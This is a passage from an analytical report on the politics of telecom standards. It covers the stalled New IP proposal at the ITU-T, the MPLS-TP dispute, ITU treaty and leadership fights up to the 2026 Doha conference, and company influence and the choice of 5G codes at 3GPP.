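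The IETF had seen no evidence that New IP was needed, but ETNO, which represents European operators, wrote that the need "still needs to be assessed". It conceded that augmented and virtual reality have requirements that current networks can hardly meet, and that nobody had yet defined some of those requirements. ETNO's main worry was that its members might have to replace their equipment before they had recovered what they paid for it. Operators were supposed to be among the main beneficiaries of New IP, since it would have given them new services to charge for, so their opposition counts for more than another standards body's.

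Sharp's discussion paper for the Internet Society, which was not presented as a final position, proposed that the Network 2030 focus group finish its work and that the study groups compare the results with what industry was already doing. Anyone interested could then take the remaining use cases to the relevant standards bodies. This proposal was more accommodating to the sponsors than the IETF's letter, though Sharp also expected a new protocol system to produce networks that could not work together.

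IEEE 802, the committee that standardizes Ethernet and Wi-Fi, gave the mildest response. In July 2020 it asked the IETF to comment on a draft statement that did not mention New IP by name. In the draft, IEEE 802 expressed interest in any work on an "evolution or a revolution" of the internet and praised communication between standards bodies. Housley (2020), in *comment on IEEE 802 position statement*, replied that the draft seemed supportive but "falls short" of calling New IP harmful, which the IETF had done. By November, slides from an IEEE (2020) committee described the plans in Study Group 13 as a perceived threat to the internet's architecture.

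These bodies disagreed about how much was wrong with IP, but RIPE NCC and ETNO were as firm as the IETF that any new work on it belonged outside the ITU. This agreement mattered more at the ITU than their disagreement, because the sponsors were asking the ITU-T to add New IP to its work programme.

### How the proposal stalled

The first reactions inside the ITU-T were mixed. Study Group 20, which covers the internet of things, saw "possible standardization opportunities" in the proposal, according to the ITU-T's *LS/r on New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2020). In February 2020, Li briefed the advisory group about Network 2030, and the group circulated his slides to all study groups with the ITU-T's *LS/o about TSAG Information Session on Network 2030* (2020).

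The proposal then moved to Study Group 13 and to Study Group 11, which deals with signalling and protocols. The sponsors needed new "Questions", the ITU-T's term for the subjects a study group may work on during a four-year period, and wanted two in each group. In Study Group 13, Question F would have covered architecture and guaranteed delay, and Question G would have covered the ManyNets idea.

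On 31 July 2020 Study Group 13 agreed on the text of 12 other Questions but postponed these two until December. By then they carried the new name Future Vertical Communication Networks, though the ITU-T record of the meeting describes the architecture as "formerly named 'NewIP'". Under the draft's one conciliatory note, existing internet technologies would be part of the solution and the group would coordinate with the IETF, but the work would focus on what those technologies could not yet support.

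The governments' disagreement came into the open at the advisory group's meeting of 21–25 September. Germany presented a paper from 23 European countries, the European Commission, RIPE NCC and GSMA, the association of mobile operators. They complained that the content was the same under a new name, and doubted that the ITU had enough expertise. Before any work began, they wanted a detailed gap analysis, which would compare each requirement with existing standards to find what was missing. The United States, Canada and Japan supported them. Huawei, China Mobile and China Telecom presented their own paper on the four Questions. Some participants argued that the vertical networks were unrelated to the internet or IP, and that Study Group 13 was the natural place to continue the focus group's work.

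The advisory group took note of the discussions in the two study groups, invited experts to join them and recommended the existing procedure for working with the IETF. It did not choose between the two sides. The meeting took decisions by consensus, so neither side could impose its view, but this favoured the opponents because the sponsors could not start work without a decision.

The IETF responded to the focus group's reports on 24 November in its *Liaison response on FG Net2030 Deliverables* (2020). It called some of the technologies interesting but found the reports too vague to serve as a basis for standards. It also did not accept their gap analysis as adequate, because many relevant standards already in use seemed to be missing. This criticism was more damaging than the claim to change control, since anyone could check it against the reports. The IETF suggested the Internet Research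 Task Force as an alternative venue, since this research body works alongside the IETF and had active groups on some of the topics.

Both sides submitted papers to the ITU-T for the December meetings. Twenty-two countries, the EU, ETNO, GSMA and RIPE NCC sponsored the European paper, *New IP, Future Vertical Communication Networks or similar proposals* (2020). Its title included "similar proposals" so that the paper would still apply if New IP were renamed again. Huawei and the two Chinese operators replied with *About fundamental differences between the Future Vertical Communication Networks (FVCN) studies* (2020), which argued that the FVCN studies were fundamentally different from those on New IP. This was hard to argue because Study Group 13 had already recorded New IP as the former name of FVCN.

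In *Internet Evolution Approaches at ITU-T*, a presentation for the Internet Society, Badran (2022) reports that Study Groups 11 and 13 then decided not to accept the Questions as new work and to stop discussing New IP at least until the next assembly. The pandemic delayed the assembly from November 2020 to March 2022. In January 2021, the advisory group agreed to keep the study groups' structure and settled the Questions for the next period itself, according to *国際電気通信連合(ITU)世界電気通信標準化総会(WTSA-20)の結果概要*, the Japanese communications ministry's summary of the assembly's results. C83 was meant to bring about a change of direction by the assembly, but little was left to decide on these matters when delegates met in Geneva, so the assembly mattered less than either side had expected.

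The study groups had thus refused the new Questions, but the halt to discussion was only temporary. Many of the individual subjects survived. The Questions that Study Group 13 agreed in July 2020 include service quality for delay-sensitive applications, industrial networks, content naming, and the integration of satellites with other networks. The accompanying description of the group's work mentions "migration from the conventional IP-based network" to a future packet network. This wording came from an older line of ITU-T work, which may be why it attracted less attention than New IP.

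Related proposals soon followed. In March 2021 Study Group 13 received proposals on "polymorphic networking", which would support several kinds of addressing and routing in one network, and on immersive communications, which cited the Network 2030 reports as a foundation. That September another study group received one on security for guaranteed-delay services. Badran also points to the 2022 assembly's resolution on cybersecurity, which refers to "intrinsic security", and to an October 2022 proposal to save energy by reducing the number of network layers.

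He presents these as a continuing threat to the internet's architecture, but they resemble New IP to varying degrees. Polymorphic networking revives the idea of mixing address types. Using fewer layers to save energy has no clear connection to New IP, and a phrase in a resolution does not create a protocol. Engineers interested in holograms or satellites would have made some proposals like these anyway. The refusal kept New IP as a package out of the work programme, but not every idea in it.

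### An earlier dispute that ended with two standards

The IETF and the ITU-T had already fought over Multiprotocol Label Switching (MPLS), with a less clear-cut result. MPLS is an IETF technology that many operators use inside their networks. A router at the network's edge attaches a short label to each packet, and later routers read the label instead of looking up the destination address. The ITU-T adapted MPLS for transport networks, which carry traffic in bulk between an operator's sites, and called its version T-MPLS.

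T-MPLS gave a conflicting meaning to one of the labels that MPLS reserves for special purposes, and it changed the rules for the counter that stops loops. Its designers assumed that their equipment would never share a network with ordinary MPLS, an assumption engineers call "ships in the night". Bryant and Morrow consider it unsafe because operators cannot guarantee that two networks will never connect, particularly when something goes wrong. Huawei relied on much the same assumption when it described New IP as a system for specialized industrial networks.

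The IETF raised these problems late in the design process. In 2008 the IETF and the ITU-T agreed on a joint project, and the ITU-T abandoned T-MPLS. The IETF would use its own procedures to extend MPLS to meet the ITU-T's requirements, creating the MPLS Transport Profile (MPLS-TP). In 2009 Bryant and Morrow presented this as a model of cooperation, though they noted how much expert time it had taken.

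The cooperation broke down over maintenance tools, which operators use to detect broken connections and measure lost or late packets. The IETF chose a method that built on the existing MPLS tools, but others backed one based on Ethernet's tools. Supporters of the Ethernet-based method argued that the IETF was taking too long, that similarity to Ethernet would be useful, and that transport networks were a separate environment whose staff wanted to work as they always had. They also argued that the market could choose between the two methods if both existed.

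Sprecher and Hong (2012) argued for a single method in *The Reasons for Selecting a Single Solution for MPLS Transport Profile*. A connection can start in one operator's network and end in another's, and the equipment at each end sends regular messages to show that the path still works. If the two ends use different methods, neither can recognize the other's messages, so the operators can no longer rely on the check. They can install translators or equipment that supports both methods, but this costs money and adds more that can go wrong. Familiar working practices depend on the management software that staff use, so they do not require a different packet format. Sprecher and Hong also doubted that the market would settle the matter. The internet still has two competing routing protocols, OSPF and IS-IS, that do the same job inside networks, and manufacturers have to support both.

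That last example also shows that duplication can be tolerable. The two routing protocols rarely need to interoperate, because a third protocol, BGP, carries routes between networks. Maintenance messages have no such intermediary, so the IETF's side had the stronger technical argument on this point.

In February 2011 Study Group 15, which handles transport networks, voted to give the Ethernet-based method first-stage approval. In the ITU-T's *Proposed scenario and actions to resolve the MPLS-TP issues in SG15* (2011), the group's chairman, Yoichi Maeda, called the vote very exceptional and explained that all attempts at compromise had failed. In a statement carried by CircleID's *ITU-T failure to adhere to its own agreements with respect to MPLS* (2011), the Internet Society protested that products using the two methods would not work together. That claim was too strong, because equipment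 can support both methods, but the Internet Society was right about the split.

The ITU-T still needed a code point for messages under the Ethernet-based method, from a registry whose rules the IETF sets. In December 2011 Maeda proposed that the study group approve both methods if the IETF assigned the code point by 10 January. The study group instead rejected the IETF-based method on 16 December, according to the ITU-T's record of *Operations, administration and maintenance mechanisms for MPLS-TP networks*, and the dispute lasted almost another year.

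In November 2012 the IETF assigned the number in *Allocation of a Generic Associated Channel Type for ITU-T MPLS Transport Profile* (2012), a document by Malcolm Betts of ZTE, a Chinese equipment maker. The document restricts the number's use to maintenance functions that both bodies had agreed on. The IETF's steering group added a note that the assignment was not an endorsement and recommended the IETF's own method instead. On 20 November the ITU-T approved both methods, the Ethernet-based one as *Operations, administration and maintenance mechanism for MPLS-TP in packet transport networks* (2012) and the IETF-based one as *Operations, administration and maintenance mechanisms for MPLS-TP networks* (2012).

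Control of the code point had let the IETF delay the rival method and limit its use, but not stop it. This helps explain why opponents of New IP fought so hard over the wording of Questions before there was a protocol. With an approved Question, a study group could have spent years on a draft and, as in 2011, put it to a vote over the IETF's objections. The IETF would also have had less leverage than it had over MPLS-TP, because a protocol with its own header would not need an entry in the IETF's registries. To travel over Ethernet, it would need a number from the IEEE instead.

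## Why governments choose one standards body over another

Anyone may submit a proposal to the IETF, but Huawei and its partners took New IP to the ITU. In standards work, forum shopping means taking a question to the organization whose rules or membership favour one's side. The term comes from law, where it describes a litigant picking the court most likely to rule in their favour.

A sponsor may also choose a standards body just for its expertise. A satellite operator that needs protection from interference goes to the ITU because the ITU keeps the international register of radio frequencies, and it would go there under almost any voting rules. To distinguish this from forum shopping, we would need to know whether the sponsor would still choose the same body if the two rival bodies swapped rules and members but kept their expertise. We can't test this directly, so the evidence has to come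 from how sponsors behave. A sponsor may be forum shopping if it passes over a body that already does the work, or if it defends a body only while that body's decisions go its way.

New IP fits the definition fairly well. The IETF had worked on guaranteed delay for decades, and one of the sponsors was a ministry, which can speak for China at the ITU but has no formal standing at the IETF. But the sponsors had not first tried the IETF and lost, and Chinese operators had long taken their proposals to the ITU. Their opponents had similar reasons for preferring the IETF. American and European companies employ many of the IETF's most active participants, so their governments give up little by leaving the Internet Protocol there.

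### What the ITU offers countries with few engineers

Every member state has one vote at an ITU Plenipotentiary or treaty conference. Africa's 54 states hold about 28% of the votes, twice as many as the EU's 27. Influence at the IETF depends on engineers who can follow a protocol for years, and an operator in a small country seldom has one to spare. But two officials can represent that country at the ITU. Regional groups also negotiate common proposals in advance, so a delegation can support a proposal even if it has no specialist in the subject.

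The ITU's place in the UN system matters too, especially to countries outside the main trade blocs. The International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) are a treaty on telephone and data services between countries. In the ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026), the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), a Russian-led group of communications authorities, complains that some states write new technology agreements in regional organizations closed to others, then refuse to develop the treaty at the ITU. Countries without such regional organizations have no other forum for these agreements.

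Russia has its own reasons for wanting a stronger ITU, so it is not an ideal spokesman for developing countries. But African governments made related points to the same expert group. Ghana supported revising the regulations, and Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon, South Africa and Tanzania submitted a paper on the difficulties that low-orbit satellite services raise. A foreign satellite company can reach customers across a continent, and a small regulator negotiating with it alone has little leverage.

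A regulator with a small technical staff can also copy an ITU-T Recommendation into an operator's licence or a public tender instead of writing its own specification. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy, and that ZTE and other Chinese companies were helping to draft ITU standards for facial recognition. Having few technical staff also makes it harder for a regulator to notice what a standard's sponsor has put in the text.

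Members of the expert group disagreed about how much anyone still uses the treaty, and two of the regions carried out surveys. European members found no operator that used it. In the RCC's region, operators cited the treaty and the related ITU-T Recommendations in their contracts, and some agreements between governments also referred to them. Each survey's results matched the position its region already held, but both may be accurate, since operators can rely on the treaty in one region and not in another.

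### Objections to the ITU as a forum

The complaint about closed documents is justified for some ITU documents but not others. The ITU restricts C83 and many other drafts to members, but it put the papers and recordings of the expert group's meetings on the group's website. How much outsiders see therefore depends on what the members choose to publish. They have been less willing to open the ITU Council's working group on internet policy. In 2022 the American business group USCIB wanted the ITU's member companies to be allowed to attend, but the governments refused. RCC's *23rd Meeting of ITU Council Working Group on International Internet-related Public Policy* (2026) mentions the working group's plans for "open multilateral consultations" and adds that only member states may take part.

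Another objection is that governments decide technical questions. At a Plenipotentiary, according to the Internet Society, companies and technical organizations generally cannot chair meetings and have few chances to speak in the main sessions. They can participate more at lower levels. A single non-government member, listed as Hill, submitted 24 of the more than 50 papers that the expert group on the regulations received from members. These papers did not give Hill any say in what happened next, because the group had to send its report to the ITU Council and then to the Plenipotentiary.

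Whether this is a fault depends on what is being decided. Governments have no special knowledge of how routers should read a header, but they have at least as good a claim as engineers to decide who should pay for connections between countries, or when a state may require an operator to block traffic. New IP was hard to assign to a standards body because its encrypted identifiers and shut-off requests raised both technical and policy questions in one specification.

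Critics also say that the ITU duplicates other bodies' work, which can be expensive, as with T-MPLS and the two sets of maintenance tools. As a general rule, though, this argument favours whichever organization started first, including the ITU on radio frequencies.

### The Dubai treaty conference of 2012

Governments had already fought over the ITU's role in the internet at the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12) in Dubai in December 2012. They met to revise the 1988 regulations, written when most international traffic was telephone calls and many operators were state monopolies.

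Part of the dispute was about money. Under the old system, two operators agreed on an accounting rate for each minute of calls between their countries, and the operator that sent more minutes paid the other, normally half the rate for each extra minute. If the rate was one dollar and a developing country received 10 million more minutes from the United States than it sent, its operator would earn five million dollars in foreign currency. Internet calls were destroying this income. The European operators' association ETNO proposed a similar principle for data, under which the sending network would pay where appropriate. Companies such as Google and Netflix, whose services send far more data than they receive, would probably have borne much of the cost.

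Russia's proposals went further. They would have given all states equal rights to manage the internet, including assigning names and addresses, and recognized each state's right to regulate its national part of the network. China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others backed a similar joint text but withdrew it during the conference.

The conference adopted a much milder treaty. It contained neither ETNO's payment rule nor Russia's provisions on names and addresses. It included an article on network security and another on unsolicited bulk messages, but states had only to "endeavour" to act under either one. Although the treaty explicitly excluded content from its scope, opponents feared that governments would use the article on bulk messages to justify filtering, since a network often has to inspect messages to recognize spam. The conference also attached a non-binding resolution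 on the internet.

The ITU's leaders had promised to proceed by consensus. Near the end, however, Iran forced a vote on a clause, backed by African countries, about states' access to international telecommunication services. The clause passed by 77 votes to 33, with eight abstentions, and the United States then announced that it would not sign the treaty. Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 did so in Dubai. Russia, China and most Arab states signed, as did Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. The United States, Japan and nearly all of Europe did not sign, and neither did India or Kenya. The split therefore was not simply between democracies and autocracies, or between rich and poor countries.

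The majority could adopt a new text but not impose it on the others, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 2012 regulations apply between two states that have both accepted them. If only one has, the 1988 regulations still apply between them. So a country can have treaty commitments on spam with one neighbour but not with another.

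According to the ITU, some members of the expert group saw no practical problem in having two versions of the treaty, and some had looked for operators hurt by this and found none. Others thought having two versions hampered the treaty and damaged the ITU's image.

Russia's proposals in Dubai are a clear example of forum shopping, because ICANN and the regional address registries already managed names and addresses, and governments had only an advisory role at ICANN. Payments between international operators are a different case. The ITU had dealt with them for well over a century, and developing countries would have had good reason to raise them there under almost any voting rule.

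In 2012, ETNO asked the ITU for a treaty rule that would have brought its members income. In 2020, when New IP threatened to cost those members money, ETNO wanted any new work on IP kept out of the ITU. Its objections to New IP may still have been right, but they cannot have rested on a consistent view that the ITU should stay out of internet matters.

### Do officials' nationalities matter?

The ITU's Secretary-General runs its secretariat and represents it in public but has no vote at its conferences. Member states elect the Secretary-General by secret ballot. In 2022 they chose between Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who headed the ITU's development bureau, and Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy minister who had also worked for Huawei. The year before, Russia and China had jointly called for a larger ITU role in internet governance, and many journalists described the election as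 a contest over the future of the internet. Bogdan-Martin won with 139 of the 172 votes cast, and Ismailov received 25.

That reading is hard to sustain. Ten years earlier 89 states had signed the Dubai treaty, and most of them evidently did not vote for Russia's candidate. Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months before the election, and Bogdan-Martin had spent almost 30 years at the ITU, where her bureau worked mainly in developing countries. A government could easily have voted for her and still wanted the ITU to do more about the internet. In November 2026 she won a second term, apparently unopposed, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*.

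Her predecessor, Houlin Zhao of China, held the office from 2015 to 2022 and was re-elected in 2018 with 176 of 178 votes. The ITU's constitution forbids its officials from taking instructions from any government, but some of Zhao's statements matched Chinese positions. In 2004, as head of the standardization bureau, he suggested letting countries allocate part of the IPv6 address space themselves. In 2019 he publicly questioned the American case against Huawei and said it was unfair to blacklist the company without proof.

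The outcomes give less support to the idea that he delivered what China wanted. New IP arrived and stalled during his second term. The countries that blocked it in the study groups did not need his consent, and he could not overrule them. Huawei probably gained more from Richard Li chairing the Network 2030 focus group.

The ITU has faced the same question about the regulations under two Secretaries-General, which allows a rough comparison. The ITU Council set up expert groups to review the treaty in 2016 and 2019, under Zhao, and in 2023, under Bogdan-Martin. The three groups held 16 meetings in total. None led to a new treaty conference, and the third group reported in March 2026 that its members still had no consensus on what to do. Russia and its neighbours did not get what they wanted under Zhao, who is Chinese, and they kept pressing their case under Bogdan-Martin, who is American.

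Other posts fit the same pattern. Malcolm Johnson, a British official, was running the ITU's standardization bureau in 2012 when the ITU-T approved the second set of MPLS tools over the IETF's objections.

These are only a few cases, all of them open disputes that governments were watching. A Secretary-General can also influence whom the secretariat hires, which workshops it funds and which partnerships it signs, and these effects would be much harder to see. USCIB supported Bogdan-Martin in 2022, so at least some companies thought the post was worth campaigning for. But there is little sign that an official's nationality has changed the result on contested standards.

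### The internet proposals in Doha

The next Plenipotentiary, PP-26, met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Its resolutions define the ITU's mandate but do not bind companies or engineers. In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), the United States asked for no change to the ITU's constitution and convention because states could change policy more efficiently by revising resolutions. Delegations argue over single words in resolutions for the same reason.

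Resolution 101 covers IP-based networks, and Resolution 102 covers internet policy and the management of names and addresses. According to USCIB, American negotiators at PP-22 in Bucharest held off more ambitious changes to Resolution 101. The adopted version recognized the importance of cooperating with the Internet Society and the IETF, among others. Resolution 102 acknowledged the need to hear from companies and technical organizations about managing internet resources. USCIB had campaigned for much of this, so its account comes from a fairly satisfied participant.

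The United States filed an amendment to Resolution 102 on 25 October, before PP-26. CircleID's *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference* lists other governments' proposed changes to related resolutions. China proposed amending Resolution 133, on domain names in non-Latin scripts. Asia-Pacific and Arab states submitted separate amendments to Resolution 180, which promotes IPv6. Asia-Pacific and African states did the same for Resolution 140, on the ITU's part in carrying out UN goals for the information society. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports further proposals on IP-based networks, the security of the domain name system, internet identifiers and payments between networks.

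Not all of these are attempts to take over the internet. Promoting IPv6 takes nothing away from the IETF, but a resolution that gave the ITU a part in assigning identifiers would give it some control over the internet. The Internet Society opposed proposals of that kind, along with any rule that would make the sender of traffic pay, which ETNO had proposed in 2012.

The sharpest disagreement was over Resolution 146, which governs the review of the telecommunication regulations. Its 2018 title referred to their "periodic review and revision". The Russian Federation (2022) wanted to keep those words and use the resolution to prepare a new text. The European states, in CEPT's *ECP 18* (2022), wanted only "review" in the title. The adopted title, in ITU's *Resolution 146 (Rev. Bucharest, 2022)* (2022), kept "periodic" and dropped "revision". The conference agreed to keep considering the regulations,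 "including their review", which postponed the question for another four years.

The expert group that followed could only list options for PP-26. Members could suspend the discussions, either outright or until they reached a consensus. They could instead set up another expert group, or call a new treaty conference to revise, simplify or abolish the regulations. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) records that at the group's last meeting, Belarus, Tajikistan and the Russian operators MegaFon and Rostelecom argued for a new conference. The RCC suggested holding it in the country that hosts the ITU-T's 2028 assembly.

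The RCC argued that interested states have a legal right to revise the treaty, and that the others would lose nothing because they could stay with the 1988 text. That is correct as far as it goes, but a revision could create a third version of a treaty that some members already consider damaged by having two, and the new version would apply only among states that mostly agree with one another anyway.

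The EU opposed both a new conference and any substantive revision, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026). The Internet Society feared a repeat of the Dubai split. Two days before PP-26 opened, a group of African countries filed their own amendment to Resolution 146. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* describes the amendment as a change to the review process. African governments had good reason to keep that process going, since many of the subjects members had raised in the expert group affect them directly, including spam, satellite services and falling income from telephone calls.

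*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the conference ended with consensus on broad priorities, including AI, resilient networks, connectivity and space communications. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the adopted texts. But the ITU did not explain in its closing announcement what happened to the internet proposals. The provisional Final Acts, posted on 27 November, were open only to authorized ITU users, so the public could not check the new wording of Resolutions 101, 102 and 146. The members probably did not decide to hold another treaty conference, because such a decision would have been hard to leave out of the announcement.

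## How companies and states gain influence inside 3GPP and the IETF

The specifications inside phones and routers come mostly from 3GPP and the IETF, whatever governments decided in Doha. Governments have little formal power there, and companies gain influence by sending engineers to do the work. Huawei was already very good at this when New IP stalled at the ITU. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, by Baron and Kanevskaia, counts attendance at 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE group that standardizes Wi-Fi. In the latest years of the data, Huawei sent more people to each of the three than any other organization, and it was the first company to lead all three.

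### From contribution to release

3GPP issues its specifications in batches called releases. Release 15, finished in 2018, was the first to specify 5G, and by late 2023 3GPP had completed Release 18, according to *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024). *Networking for the Metaverse* (2023) explains that the work normally has three stages: one working group writes the requirements for a service, others design the architecture, and others write the protocols. Each stage usually begins with a non-binding study, followed by "normative" work that produces the text manufacturers build from.

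Suppose a company wants 5G phones to use a new method of correcting transmission errors. Before a meeting of RAN1, the working group for the lowest layer of the radio link, its engineers upload a contribution to 3GPP's public server, typically a few pages with simulation results. Rival companies upload their own. Delegates argue in the session and at greater length outside it, and those who can agree add their companies' names to a joint paper called a "way forward". If nobody sustains an objection, the chair records an agreement. An editor turns it into specification text, and one of the three plenary groups above the working groups approves the text for a release. Anyone who wants to alter it later must submit a change request.

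A company needs people at nearly every step. At its August 2016 meeting, RAN1 dealt with 29 contributions and 12 way-forward papers on error correction but did not get to another 56 contributions, so companies were competing for the group's time as well as on the merits of their proposals. A large delegation can follow several discussions at once, check a rival's simulations and redraft a compromise overnight. Companies also have to keep attending, because a 3GPP member that misses more than two meetings in a row loses its vote. The Washington think tank ITIF, in *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), puts the cost at around $300,000 a year per engineer. CircleID (2018) reported that the American chip designer Qualcomm sent 60 people to 3GPP, which at that rate would cost $18 million a year.

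Chairs have influence because they run the discussion and decide whether the group has reached consensus. 3GPP's working groups elect them every two years by secret ballot. Winning in the first round takes 71% of the vote, the same threshold as for technical votes. The rules normally prevent a chair and vice-chair from coming from the same region or corporate group. Chairs must be impartial, but their employers still pay them.

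Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, tested whether people become chairs because of their personal characteristics or their employer. For 110 appointments at 3GPP and 585 at the IETF, they compared each new chair of an existing group with everyone who had attended in the previous year. Experience was the best predictor of appointment at both organizations. After controlling for experience, expertise and the employer's general involvement in standards, they found no detectable advantage at 3GPP in working for one of the five most active companies (Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm). At the IETF, working for one of these five roughly doubled a person's odds compared with working for another of the 20 most active organizations.

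That is awkward for the IETF, where people are supposed to participate as individuals. The 3GPP result is less certain, because a moderate advantage could easily go undetected in 110 appointments. Companies can also buy experience by paying an engineer to attend for ten years or hiring one who already has. Huawei has recruited far more experienced participants than any other company, according to Baron and Kanevskaia's other study. Qualcomm and Intel helped fund the research centre where Baron works.

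Allies also help companies gain influence. *Competing through cooperation*, a study that follows companies in 3GPP over time, links membership of outside technical consortia to more contributions to new specifications, though ambitious companies may be more likely to join consortia in the first place. Companies that had become central in the committees could then gain further influence through change requests. Customers can be useful allies too. CircleID argued that Nokia, Ericsson and other suppliers did not dare oppose China's three big operators, by far the largest buyers of equipment. It offered little evidence, but suppliers have an obvious reason to hesitate to oppose a customer's proposal.

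At the IETF, an engineer posts a draft and a working group may adopt it. Area directors appoint the groups' chairs without an election. Influence depends heavily on writing. In Baron and Kanevskaia's data for 2014–2017, chairs had written an average of 12 of the IETF's published documents, known as RFCs, compared with two for attendees generally. Employees of the five most active companies had written about twice as many as other attendees. These averages don't distinguish participants by nationality, and they count unused RFCs the same as widely used ones.

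### How a technical choice becomes a royalty

A patent is standard-essential if nobody can make a product that follows the standard without using the patented invention. The owner could then demand almost any price, so standards bodies ask for a licensing promise in advance. Hjelm's *Standards and Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Global Communication* summarizes the ITU policy, under which an owner can waive its rights or agree to license them to everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If the owner refuses both, the ITU cannot issue the Recommendation. 3GPP's partner bodies ask for similar promises. These promises don't specify what price is reasonable, and companies often end up in court over it.

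If 3GPP adopts a method that a company has patented, every phone maker in the world needs a licence, but those patents may earn nothing if 3GPP chooses an equally good alternative. In 2021 Huawei expected to charge $2.50 per 5G handset, according to ITIF, so a manufacturer selling 100 million a year could owe $250 million annually. Earlier reports put Ericsson's rate at $5 and Qualcomm's at up to $16.25. These rates cover whole portfolios, so an extra patent does not add a fixed amount to the bill, but it helps the patent holder in negotiations. Large manufacturers also license patents to one another, which reduces what they pay.

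Companies fought over mobile standards long before China was a serious competitor. In the late 1990s ETSI chose a 3G radio technology that Ericsson and Nokia had sponsored. Qualcomm threatened to withhold its patents unless ETSI made the technology compatible with Qualcomm's preferred system, and Qualcomm and Ericsson sued each other. According to Hjelm, the dispute halted work on the 3G radio standards.

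Patent counts are a poor guide to who won such contests. Companies declare which of their own patents may be essential, and the standards bodies do not check. Huawei had the most 5G patents in a 2026 ranking by the data company LexisNexis. MLex (2026), which LexisNexis owns, reports that Qualcomm moves ahead of Huawei when the ranking accounts for how often other patents cite a company's patents and how many countries they cover. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* puts the 5G licensing market at $15 billion a year. One percentage point of that market is worth $150 million, so every large patent owner has a reason to prefer the counting method that favours it.

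### Choosing the codes for 5G

Radio noise corrupts some of the bits a phone receives. An error-correcting code adds extra bits that let the phone recover the original message. 4G used turbo codes for data. For 5G, companies proposed improved turbo codes, low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes and polar codes.

In an LDPC code, the sender chooses the extra bits so that many small groups of bits each add up to an even number. If a group adds up to an odd number, at least one of its bits is wrong, so the receiver revises its estimates of the bits and checks again. A chip can check many groups at the same time, so these codes suit very fast data. The American engineer Robert Gallager invented them in the early 1960s.

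Polar codes are newer. Erdal Arıkan, a professor in Ankara, published them in 2009, and Huawei then invested heavily in them. If a channel loses half its bits at random, a sender with two bits, *a* and *b*, can transmit *a + b* and *b*, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The receiver needs both transmissions to recover *a*, so it fails 75% of the time. If it already knows *a*, it can recover *b* from either transmission and fails only 25% of the time. Applying the same step to pairs of pairs gives four positions with failure rates of about 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. After many rounds, nearly every position is either almost perfect or almost useless. The sender puts data in the good positions and fills the bad ones with fixed values that the receiver already knows.

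At the August 2016 meeting, companies divided into three camps over the code for 5G's data channel:

- Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and Intel wanted LDPC, as did the Chinese companies ZTE, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo.
- Ericsson, LG, Orange and CATT, a Chinese state-owned research institute, wanted turbo codes, with LDPC for the highest speeds.
- Huawei, China Mobile and China Unicom wanted polar codes, and so did Deutsche Telekom, Telecom Italia and Vodafone.

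RAN1 put off the decision until its October meeting in Lisbon. The chair's notes, quoted in AccelerComm's *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), required the group to agree on both its choice and the observations behind it. Two days before the meeting, Huawei (2016) announced that it had reached 27 gigabits per second with polar codes in a field trial. The turbo camp replied in Lisbon with AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), which Ericsson, Orange and LG co-signed. The signatories saw "significant risk" in polar codes because nobody had yet built a commercial version, and they doubted that the decoding hardware would be compact and energy-efficient enough. They also raised concerns about flexible LDPC decoders. These were legitimate engineering points, but each favoured the code the signatories wanted.

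In Lisbon the group chose LDPC for large blocks of data. At the next meeting, in Reno in November, it chose LDPC for small data blocks too, and polar codes for all but the very shortest messages on the control channel. The control channel carries the short instructions that tell a phone when and how to send and receive. Signals Research Group, whose analysts attended the Reno meeting, called the result "an agreement of sorts" in *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016).

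The result can be defended on technical grounds, since polar codes work well for short messages and LDPC codes suit long blocks at high speed. It was also a convenient bargain, because each of the two strongest camps got a code into every 5G phone, though manufacturers had to build two decoders. Patents on the control channel's code are as essential as those on the data channel's, even though the control channel carries far fewer bits, because a phone that cannot decode its control instructions cannot receive any data.

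The companies that lost on each channel adapted quickly. By June 2017, Qualcomm had built a 5G prototype that used polar codes for the control channel and LDPC for data (Qualcomm, 2017). A chip company gains more from a common standard, even one it partly dislikes, than from a better code that no network uses.

### The row over Lenovo

Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker that also owns Motorola's phone business, supported LDPC for data in Lisbon and polar codes in Reno. In May 2018 Chinese social media users accused it of betraying Huawei by siding with Qualcomm. Lenovo's co-founder, Liu Chuanzhi, responded that Chinese companies "should be united" (Defense One, 2021). Huawei had thanked Lenovo for supporting polar codes.

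Defense One reports that Lenovo's representative changed the vote after the backlash, but 3GPP had settled the codes in 2016, 18 months earlier. ITIF also treats the switch as possible evidence of coordinated voting. Lenovo had supported using different codes for different purposes, which the final agreement adopted.

The row is still evidence of pressure, though the visible pressure came from the public rather than an official order. Before 2018, a Chinese company could probably support a foreign rival's proposal in a technical working group without anyone at home noticing. Since then, its managers have known that doing so might provoke a public backlash. The divisions among Chinese companies in August 2016 are therefore better evidence of how they behaved then than of how they would behave over 6G.

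### What the counts measure

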